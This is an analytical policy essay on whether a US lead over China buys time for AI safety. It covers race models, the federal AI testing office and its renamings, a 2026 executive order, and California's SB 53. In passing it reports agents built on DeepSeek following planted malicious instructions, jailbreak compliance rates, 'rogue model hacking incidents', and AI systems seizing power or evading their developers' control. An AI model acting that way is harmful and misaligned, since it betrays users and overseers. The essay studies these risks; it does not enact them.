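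Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty with China is a fanciful hope when the stakes are this high. He argues that Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. In AI, cheating could be decisive if it produced a lead of even a few months. He wants the democracies to have a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years instead. They could "cash in" parts of it by pausing for six months while AI was rapidly improving itself, or by moving much of their compute from making models more capable to aligning them. A two-month lead would leave no margin for this. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

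Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" a few months later in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, quotes the key passage to attack it. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition, until even its worst adversaries preferred to stop competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand.

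Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making sure its own systems were safe. He said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back, and that accelerating leaves less time to be careful. He therefore favoured export controls, though he admitted that the whole plan might be futile.

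Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and says that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to skip safety measures before releasing a model, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also gives reasons to worry about Chinese developers in particular. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

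Anthropic would benefit commercially from several of the policies in the paper, since Chinese companies compete with it and copy its models through distillation. That is a reason to look closely at the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### A model of speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how a lead can affect safety in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. If it fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone.

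Success is worth 1 to the winner and, to every other team, 1 minus that team's "enmity". Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, so that A's lead is 0.3. Both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. A chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. B now has two options:

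- B can draw level by cutting its own safety to 0.3. It then has a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1, so its expected payoff is 0.3.
- B can let A win. There is a 60 per cent chance that A succeeds, which is worth 0.5 to B, so B's expected payoff is again 0.3.

If A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B has nothing to gain by overtaking. If A chose 0.7, B could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4 and get a payoff of almost 0.4, against 0.35 for letting A win. So 0.6 is the highest safety level A can choose without giving B a reason to overtake, and it leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

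In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Other values give these results:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |

The first three rows support Aschenbrenner and Amodei, since a longer lead makes the leader much safer if enmity stays the same. But a strategy that lengthens the lead from 0.3 to 0.5 and also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 40 to 50 per cent. Lengthening the lead reduces the risk only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

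The paper gives every team the same enmity, but in the example B's enmity limits A, because A has to worry about what B would risk to stop it. For the United States, then, the relevant enmity is how much Chinese leaders dread an American victory. An "eternal 1991" may sound pleasant in San Francisco, but Chinese leaders associate 1991 with the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Knowing more about each other's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both know everything, it rises to two-thirds on average, because close races are common and a team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut corners. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful than one that is guessing, so good information helps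 the United States to be cautious only if it shows a large lead.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out two important things. The teams in their model cannot work to increase their lead, so nothing they do to get ahead can alarm a rival. The leader also gains nothing by winning by a wider margin than it needs, so it uses its whole lead for safety. The model therefore supports the claim that a lead allows a team to be more cautious, but it does not show whether a real government would be.

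### Building a lead and keeping it

If Anthropic's estimate is right, the United States would have to make its lead several times longer to reach even the low end of the target. Chip controls are the main tool for doing so, and Washington has loosened some of them since 2025. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviews the essay's forecasts and finds that they did better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security effort, but commercial deals and looser export controls came instead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country will keep a decisive lead for long.

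A government also has to know how far ahead it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of them are often wrong. Anthropic calls its own estimate "necessarily uncertain". A government that overestimates its lead may devote six months to safety when it doesn't have six months to spare. Officials tend to regard that mistake as much worse than underestimating the lead, so they will probably err towards underestimating it and devote no time to safety.

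In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a more serious problem. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A government about to fall permanently behind would have good reason to attack the other side's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use hackers or conventional weapons, hoping to avoid a nuclear response. Katzke and Futerman think it would hold back only if it didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project, or believed it could still win.

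That last condition creates a dilemma for the lead argument. A rival that thinks it can still win is in a close race, which the lead was supposed to prevent. A long and obvious lead gives the leader time to be careful, but it is also the follower's strongest reason to attack.

Aschenbrenner saw this danger, and it is one reason he wanted to offer China a deal. But the country making the offer would soon be able to dominate everyone else, and Beijing would have to trust its promise not to. *Against racing to AGI* argues that preventive war is especially plausible when a country cannot make such a promise credible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also opposes racing but is less sure that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. The risk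 would be greater if one side's AI were visibly improving itself, so the objection is strongest in the future Aschenbrenner predicts.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that if AI improves gradually, the follower has time to build its own version and the lead never becomes decisive. If AI improves in a sudden leap, the lead may be decisive, but people are also most likely to lose control of the system then. A defender of the lead can answer that extra months matter most at that point. That is true if researchers can learn enough about such a system in six months to make it safe, but nobody knows whether they can.

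### Spending it on caution

Even if the United States gets a two-year lead, someone has to decide to use that time for safety. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in alignment. The Biden administration was more concerned about safety, but it wanted as large a lead as possible in chips, which left none of that lead to give up for it.

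Anthropic's paper has the same difficulty. In its hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". A country that used its lead to be more cautious would see it shrink, or at least stop growing. The paper says the lead would give democracies breathing room to set rules for AI, but its policy requests are about restricting chips, stopping distillation and exporting American AI. None of them would make an American company test a model for longer. Anthropic has asked for such rules elsewhere, and in June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation" of the kind that applies to cars, aircraft and drugs. The company evidently wants both the lead and the caution, but its 2028 paper shows how easily the lead can become the goal.

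The paper also calls "race" a misleading word because the competition has no finish line. The correction is sensible, but it creates a problem for the argument. Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as the finish line, so he can say that the time to slow down is shortly before reaching it. If the contest never ends, a lead is always useful, and there is never an obvious time to give some of it up.

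A national lead may not buy time for the companies that build the models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier. If they are only weeks apart, each is in a close race even when China is two years behind, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds that more teams usually mean more danger. Amodei answers that American companies, unlike rival countries, can all be put under the same law. This is a good answer, and it means the lead argument works only with domestic regulation.

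Yet the argument for a lead also gives people a reason to oppose that regulation. In the same interview, Amodei raised the objection that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down with safety laws, and said, "That argument is absolutely correct." He meant that the country should first build a margin with export controls and then regulate. But the lead has remained a matter of months since then, so a lobbyist could quote him against any safety bill proposed in that time.

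*Against racing to AGI* sets out a respectable argument, on behalf of its opponents, for a leader to wait before slowing down. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to align them, both to study and to use as assistants. On that view, a pause in 2026 would waste time that would be much more valuable later. The drawback is that the same argument always favours waiting a little longer, and nobody can be sure of recognising the right moment to slow down.

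A single pause is also unlikely to be enough. *Against racing to AGI* lists several routes to catastrophe, including AI systems seizing power because their goals are wrong, a person or group using obedient AI to dominate everyone else, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that societies cannot absorb, and a gradual handover of decisions to AI until people no longer have control. Some of these could happen long after the first AGI. Six months of extra alignment research would do little to prevent a war or an American dictatorship. Aschenbrenner hopes that American institutions would hold, but Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine democracy at home, because whoever controlled the system would have more power than the usual checks could contain.

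Defenders of this argument can accept that a leader might not be careful. They can still say that a long lead is valuable because it gives a careful government the choice to slow down for safety, which it would not have without a lead. I would make the claim more modestly than Aschenbrenner does, but the criticisms above don't refute it.

 
The calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026 gave the American government its first real occasion to make that choice.

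### How the rival responds

Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks trying to get ahead is self-defeating. The entente strategy includes "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build AGI. If the West does this, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners. He calls this a suicide race because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose if nobody knows how to control AGI, no matter who builds it first. He wants each country, purely for its own protection, to ban AI that its makers cannot show to be controllable, and to use the rest.

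Much of this disagreement is about which outcome people fear more. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely, and that a Chinese victory would be bad but survivable, will agree with Tegmark. Someone who expects alignment to go reasonably well but fears a permanent dictatorship will find Aschenbrenner more convincing.

Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and call this a trust dilemma. Each country's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 when both hold back, 2 when both race and 0 for holding back alone. Swapping the two highest payoffs turns this into a trust dilemma, in which a government does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The payoffs only represent a ranking,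 so the exact threshold means little. But a few speeches about military superiority could make a government near the threshold change course.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that China is racing. China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party recognizes the importance of AGI. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that essays like his help to create the dangerous world they describe.

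Amodei would probably reply that Beijing will react to what AI can do and how much money it makes, regardless of what people in California write. That is plausible. He is also sceptical that the two countries will agree to much restraint. He told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American officials who went to discuss AI safety had found little interest on the Chinese side. He thought a treaty might make things 10 per cent safer and would be worth having for that. But he thought two hostile powers would give up much more only if they saw compelling evidence of danger, and he urged people who want a pause to concentrate on producing that evidence.

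The critics reply that countries' fear for their own survival could be enough to stop them from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Leonard Dung worked on that paper, *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so the academic case against racing has fewer independent sources than the number of papers suggests.

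Both camps accept sharing safety techniques with a rival. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends sharing alignment methods in the same way. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods.

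### Protecting model weights

The argument for a lead most directly supports protecting model weights from theft, a measure that isn't meant to slow anyone's research. A successful theft could end a two-year lead in an afternoon, and the original developer's precautions would no longer matter much. *Summary of Situational Awareness* lists this among the essay's main conclusions.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were handing their secrets to China "on a silver platter". He was especially worried about the theft of a model that could do AI research. China could run many copies of it to build better models, and if it took fewer precautions than the United States, it might reach superintelligence first. Export controls would still limit how many copies China could run, so export controls and laboratory security reinforce each other.

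Stronger security avoids several of the objections to seeking a lead. It doesn't require the United States to build anything faster, and it threatens Beijing less than a plan for military superiority does. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *chanamessinger's shortform* argues that a lead maintained mainly through information security adds little risk, while one that depends on staying technologically ahead brings back the dangers of acceleration.

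Advocates can also make a good case for protecting AI models on security grounds, without mentioning a race. North Korea or a terrorist group could steal a model, as well as China, and an AI system with the wrong goals might try to copy itself onto outside computers. Giving these reasons should help the measure survive a change in China policy.

However, securing servers doesn't stop people from sharing the algorithmic secrets behind a model's weights. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could explain the most important of these secrets in an hour-long call. Server security also doesn't stop a company from publishing its weights. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he didn't want a very powerful model to reach China by theft or by release, so a consistent supporter of the lead argument should be willing to restrict some American developers too.

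*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that secrecy makes public debate about the dangers harder, and *Racing to the Precipice* notes that it can get in the way of building trust between teams. An agreement between the United States and China would need a way for each country to check what the other was training. Foreign inspectors can do that without copying any weights, but a laboratory organised to exclude all foreigners will find it difficult to admit them.

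The argument that a lead over China buys time for safety entrenched the belief in a race among the safety advocates who used it, and Amodei conceded the main objection to safety laws when he made it. The argument also narrowed what advocates asked for, because they put off treaties and slower development until the lead was long enough, and it never seemed to be. The benefit most likely to last is better security for model weights. Defenders of the argument are right that a cautious government would rather be two years ahead than two months, and if China was always going to race, seeking that lead may have done little harm.

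## Federal testing of AI models in the United States

A government that wanted to use a lead over China to be careful would first need to know how dangerous its own companies' newest models were. Since late 2023, a small office in the US Commerce Department has tried to find out by testing them. The Biden administration created the office to study safety, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice and kept it because, officials say, it helps the United States compete.

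### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated AI safety broadly, covering discrimination, workers' rights and the labelling of AI-generated content as well as catastrophic risks. It required companies training the largest models to send the government their safety test results. It singled out models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out powerful cyberattacks, and models that could escape human control through deception.

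The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days later and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. The institute wrote guidelines, studied ways to authenticate AI-generated content and tested models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major models before release. The institute could share its findings with the companies but couldn't block a release.

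Biden's officials were already presenting the institute as a national-security body before they left office. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 on American "leadership" in AI made it the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. The memorandum directed the institute to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. So in 2024 officials counted something close to loss of control as a national-security risk.

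### What the renaming changed

Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 but left the institute in place. In March, NIST sent its outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and asked them to reduce "ideological bias." At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which removed "safety" from the name as well.

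Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He also said that CAISI would make sure AI systems stayed secure. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard the next day, found the language somewhat contradictory. A week earlier, Lutnick had made a simpler case for testing, saying that people want somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and adding that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

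The table compares the main tasks under the two presidents with those in the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with classified tests |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Escape from human control | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | No | No |
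| Bias and discrimination | Part of the wider 2023 order | No | No |
| Chinese models | Not a separate task | Capabilities, hidden flaws, foreign influence | No |
| Work abroad | Shared testing methods with other institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign rules; seek "U.S. dominance" of standards | No |

CAISI's 2025 mandate was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would resist its makers than that a model writes working attack code, so this focus makes CAISI less likely to test for the danger that many safety advocates fear most.

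CAISI still carried on much of the original work and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described flaws in their safeguards that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the renaming as a continuation of the institute's "core mission". He credited bipartisan support for "maintaining U.S. leadership in AI" while monitoring what the technology can do.

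### The Action Plan and the tests of Chinese models

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Despite its title, the plan contained several things safety advocates wanted. It directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and robustness against attack. The stated reason was that the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems. Loss-of-control research thus remained in federal policy as a way to make AI dependable enough for defence. The plan also directed NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

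Anthropic called the plan's emphasis on preparing for future risks "appropriate and excellent". It had also wanted companies to be required to publish information about their safety testing, which it described as a step towards "securing American AI leadership". The plan did little about such transparency. Through the plan, advocates who presented safety as a way to compete got research and voluntary tests from the White House, but no requirements for companies.

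CAISI's best-known publication under its new name is its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. Besides the jailbreaking result that Anthropic later cited, CAISI found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than American models did. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

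These are real safety findings that could help anyone deciding whether to install DeepSeek, but Lutnick presented them as evidence of American superiority. A comparison with Chinese models can show that American models are safer without showing that they are safe enough.

### Money and staff

Congress gave the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. For fiscal year 2026 it again allowed up to $10 million, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The institute's funding limit therefore stayed the same at first after it was renamed.

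The administration then asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, while NIST's total budget would fall from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The first reason it gives for the increase is that CAISI would speed up innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and American "dominance over foreign competitors". It then lists testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of Chinese models, but does not mention loss of control. Members of Congress used similar language when they requested the money in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which calls NIST's work on testing and interpretability critical to "maintaining the United States' edge".

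The proposal to more than double CAISI's budget while cutting its parent agency by half is the best evidence that competition framing helps to pay for safety work. But it is only a request, and even $28 million is modest compared with the £100 million that Britain's equivalent started with in 2023. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, described CAISI as a "tiny" division without a permanent leader.

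### Mythos and the postponed order

For most of 2025 the White House showed little interest in testing models before release. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could break into major operating systems and applications on its own. Anthropic shared it with 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them and the government.

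Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model. In *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, Binkley and O'Brien (2026) trace the push for government vetting to such alarm among banks and other institutions. This security argument for vetting did not depend on competition with China.

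On May 5 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from putting speed first "in a bid to beat China". Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that officials were fighting over who should lead the testing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the lead through CAISI, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. The agencies had a reasonable case, since CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced hacking expertise. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

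The draft order that came out of these arguments was mild. Developers could choose to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The draft stated explicitly that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support for the arrangement, and the White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign the order on May 21.

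David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all took their concerns to the president between the evening of May 20 and the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls*. Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March, and Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced models. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

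*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists Sacks's reported fears that voluntary review would harden into licensing, slow American companies down and hand China the lead. According to Kahn, Sacks also worried that a future administration could easily make the process compulsory. This last concern is an ordinary objection to regulation and does not depend on competition with China.

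Other explanations for the postponement have little to do with China. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* cites some sources who said that several chief executives could not attend. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was something "doomers" wanted. Trump's remark about the lead may have been his public justification for a decision made partly on other grounds. Even so, it is telling that he cited the race when he had to defend dropping a voluntary programme. None of these accounts mentions Sacks or Trump quoting a safety advocate in support. Sacks had long accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, so he is unlikely to have learned the race premise from the company.

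### What Trump signed

Trump signed the order 12 days later, on June 2, although observers had thought it was dead. Gizmodo had published the draft in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The two versions are otherwise nearly identical, and both open by claiming that the United States leads the world because it refuses to "stifle this innovation".

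The law firm Jones Walker argues that officials shortened the review period because opponents thought the review hurt competitiveness. If officials had believed the review did important safety work, the firm says, they would have seen losing two-thirds of the period as a sacrifice. That is plausible, but there was also a practical reason to shorten it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months and that CAISI might lack the staff to review a queue of them. Thirty days may be enough for a focused test of hacking ability, but it is much less likely to be enough for studying whether a model hides its intentions.

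The order doesn't call for such a study anyway. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. The order doesn't name CAISI, and the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

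The race therefore influenced the final text less than the quarrel in May suggests. It helped to cut the number of days, but the draft was already restricted to hacking because Mythos had frightened officials about it.

### Voluntary review in practice

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing in private. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

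The government soon went beyond voluntary review. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the result as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, and Americans lost access too. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for clearance to release the model widely. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable.

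The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly treat the programme as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a liberal think tank and a strong critic of Trump, but the complaint also came from the right. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system "de facto" and "involuntary" licensing. The government therefore had much of what Sacks said he feared, within weeks of an order that disclaimed it.

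The United States held back two frontier models through export controls, which are an awkward way to decide whether a product is safe for anyone, even if a safety advocate might count the result as a success. The legal publication Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that has no basis in statute, and the order cites no such basis. A president who can clear or hold back models case by case can also favour one company over another. Anthropic was in court with the same administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose.

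The White House finished its testing framework in early August and showed it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that even American allies did not know whether they would get early access to models. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, what has leaked suggests that the framework leaves out many of the core concerns about AI safety.

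Some secrecy is sensible because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. But outside researchers can no longer check the government's methods, and the public no longer learns the results. Testing for one danger can also miss a related one. A benchmark that measures how well a model hacks on request does not measure whether it will hack without permission, which is the concern in the "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" that the Center for American Progress mentions.

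By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press found that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News published the story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), under a headline about the center's independence. The later White House accord with AI companies is part of the debate over slowing development.

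### Did the framing save the office or narrow it?

The new justification may well have saved the office, which might have closed if it had insisted on keeping the word "safety". Trump campaigned against Biden's executive order, yet the testing office that grew out of it has lasted through nearly two years of his presidency, and it has kept its expertise and its agreements with companies. When Mythos appeared, the government already had people who knew how to test a frontier model.

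The list of tasks is equally strong evidence of narrowing. It no longer includes work on AI-generated content or any explicit duty to test for loss of control. It also leaves out bias and fairness, though a Republican administration would probably have dropped them without any talk of China, because it objected to them over censorship and ideology.

Security and competition are separate arguments, though both readings tend to treat them as one. The tasks that survived from the Biden years, testing for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, are the ones with a plain security justification. Competition with China explains the tasks that officials added, such as comparing American models with Chinese ones and opposing foreign regulation. In 2026 the two arguments conflicted. Alarm about hacking led to the executive order, while fear of losing the lead delayed and weakened it.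 The security argument therefore probably did more to save the office, and the competition argument mainly changed its purpose.

Britain, a rough comparison, renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government talked much more about national security and economic growth than about beating China. The institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched an international fund for alignment research.

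The retreat from work on bias was therefore not limited to the United States, and it did not depend on a race. The British example also suggests that a security institute can keep loss of control on its agenda. However, the British case is not independent of the American one, because Kyle announced the change only days after Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive concern about AI safety at a summit in Paris. Britain also has fewer frontier companies that could complain about losing a lead.

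In May 2026, the premise that the United States is in an AI race was enough to delay even a voluntary safety measure, but the people who used that premise did not need to learn it from safety advocates. Federal testing has narrowed to hacking, weapons and Chinese models, partly because of the race, and the public sees less of it. Defenders of the race argument can say that a working test office survived a change of government, which few safety measures from 2023 did. The office still depends on yearly funding, voluntary agreements and a president who can change the rules on short notice.

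## State safety laws and the attempt to override them

Unlike the federal government, California and New York have passed laws that impose safety duties on AI companies. The legislators behind these laws argued mostly from public safety and transparency, while the people who brought up China were mainly opponents. That makes the states a useful comparison with the chip controls and the federal testing office. The comparison is rough because both states have Democratic governors, and a bill that passes in Sacramento might fail in Washington regardless of what anyone says about China.

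### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, was the more demanding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers of the largest models would have needed a way to turn their models off and would have had to give their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists further requirements, including safeguards before training began, yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of a model's compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

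OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", as quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The rival here is any place outside California where engineers might move.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, even when they did harmless work, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about curtailing innovation, but he didn't mention China. He may have heard the argument about China and chosen not to repeat it. He also pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national-security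 risks but had a new name and mandate eight months after the veto.

Newsom's objections led to an expert working group, and Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and every three months send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their own models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

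The law lets each company decide how careful to be, then requires it to follow the commitments it makes. It is much less demanding than SB 1047, but it covers loss of control, the danger that federal officials dropped from their list. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

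The findings at the start of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, justify it by citing transparency, public trust and the need to warn authorities early. They open by saying that California leads the world in AI, and the announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), emphasizes that lead more. But neither text argues that the state needs the law to beat a named rival, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would not affect the reasons they give for SB 53.

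### New York's RAISE Act

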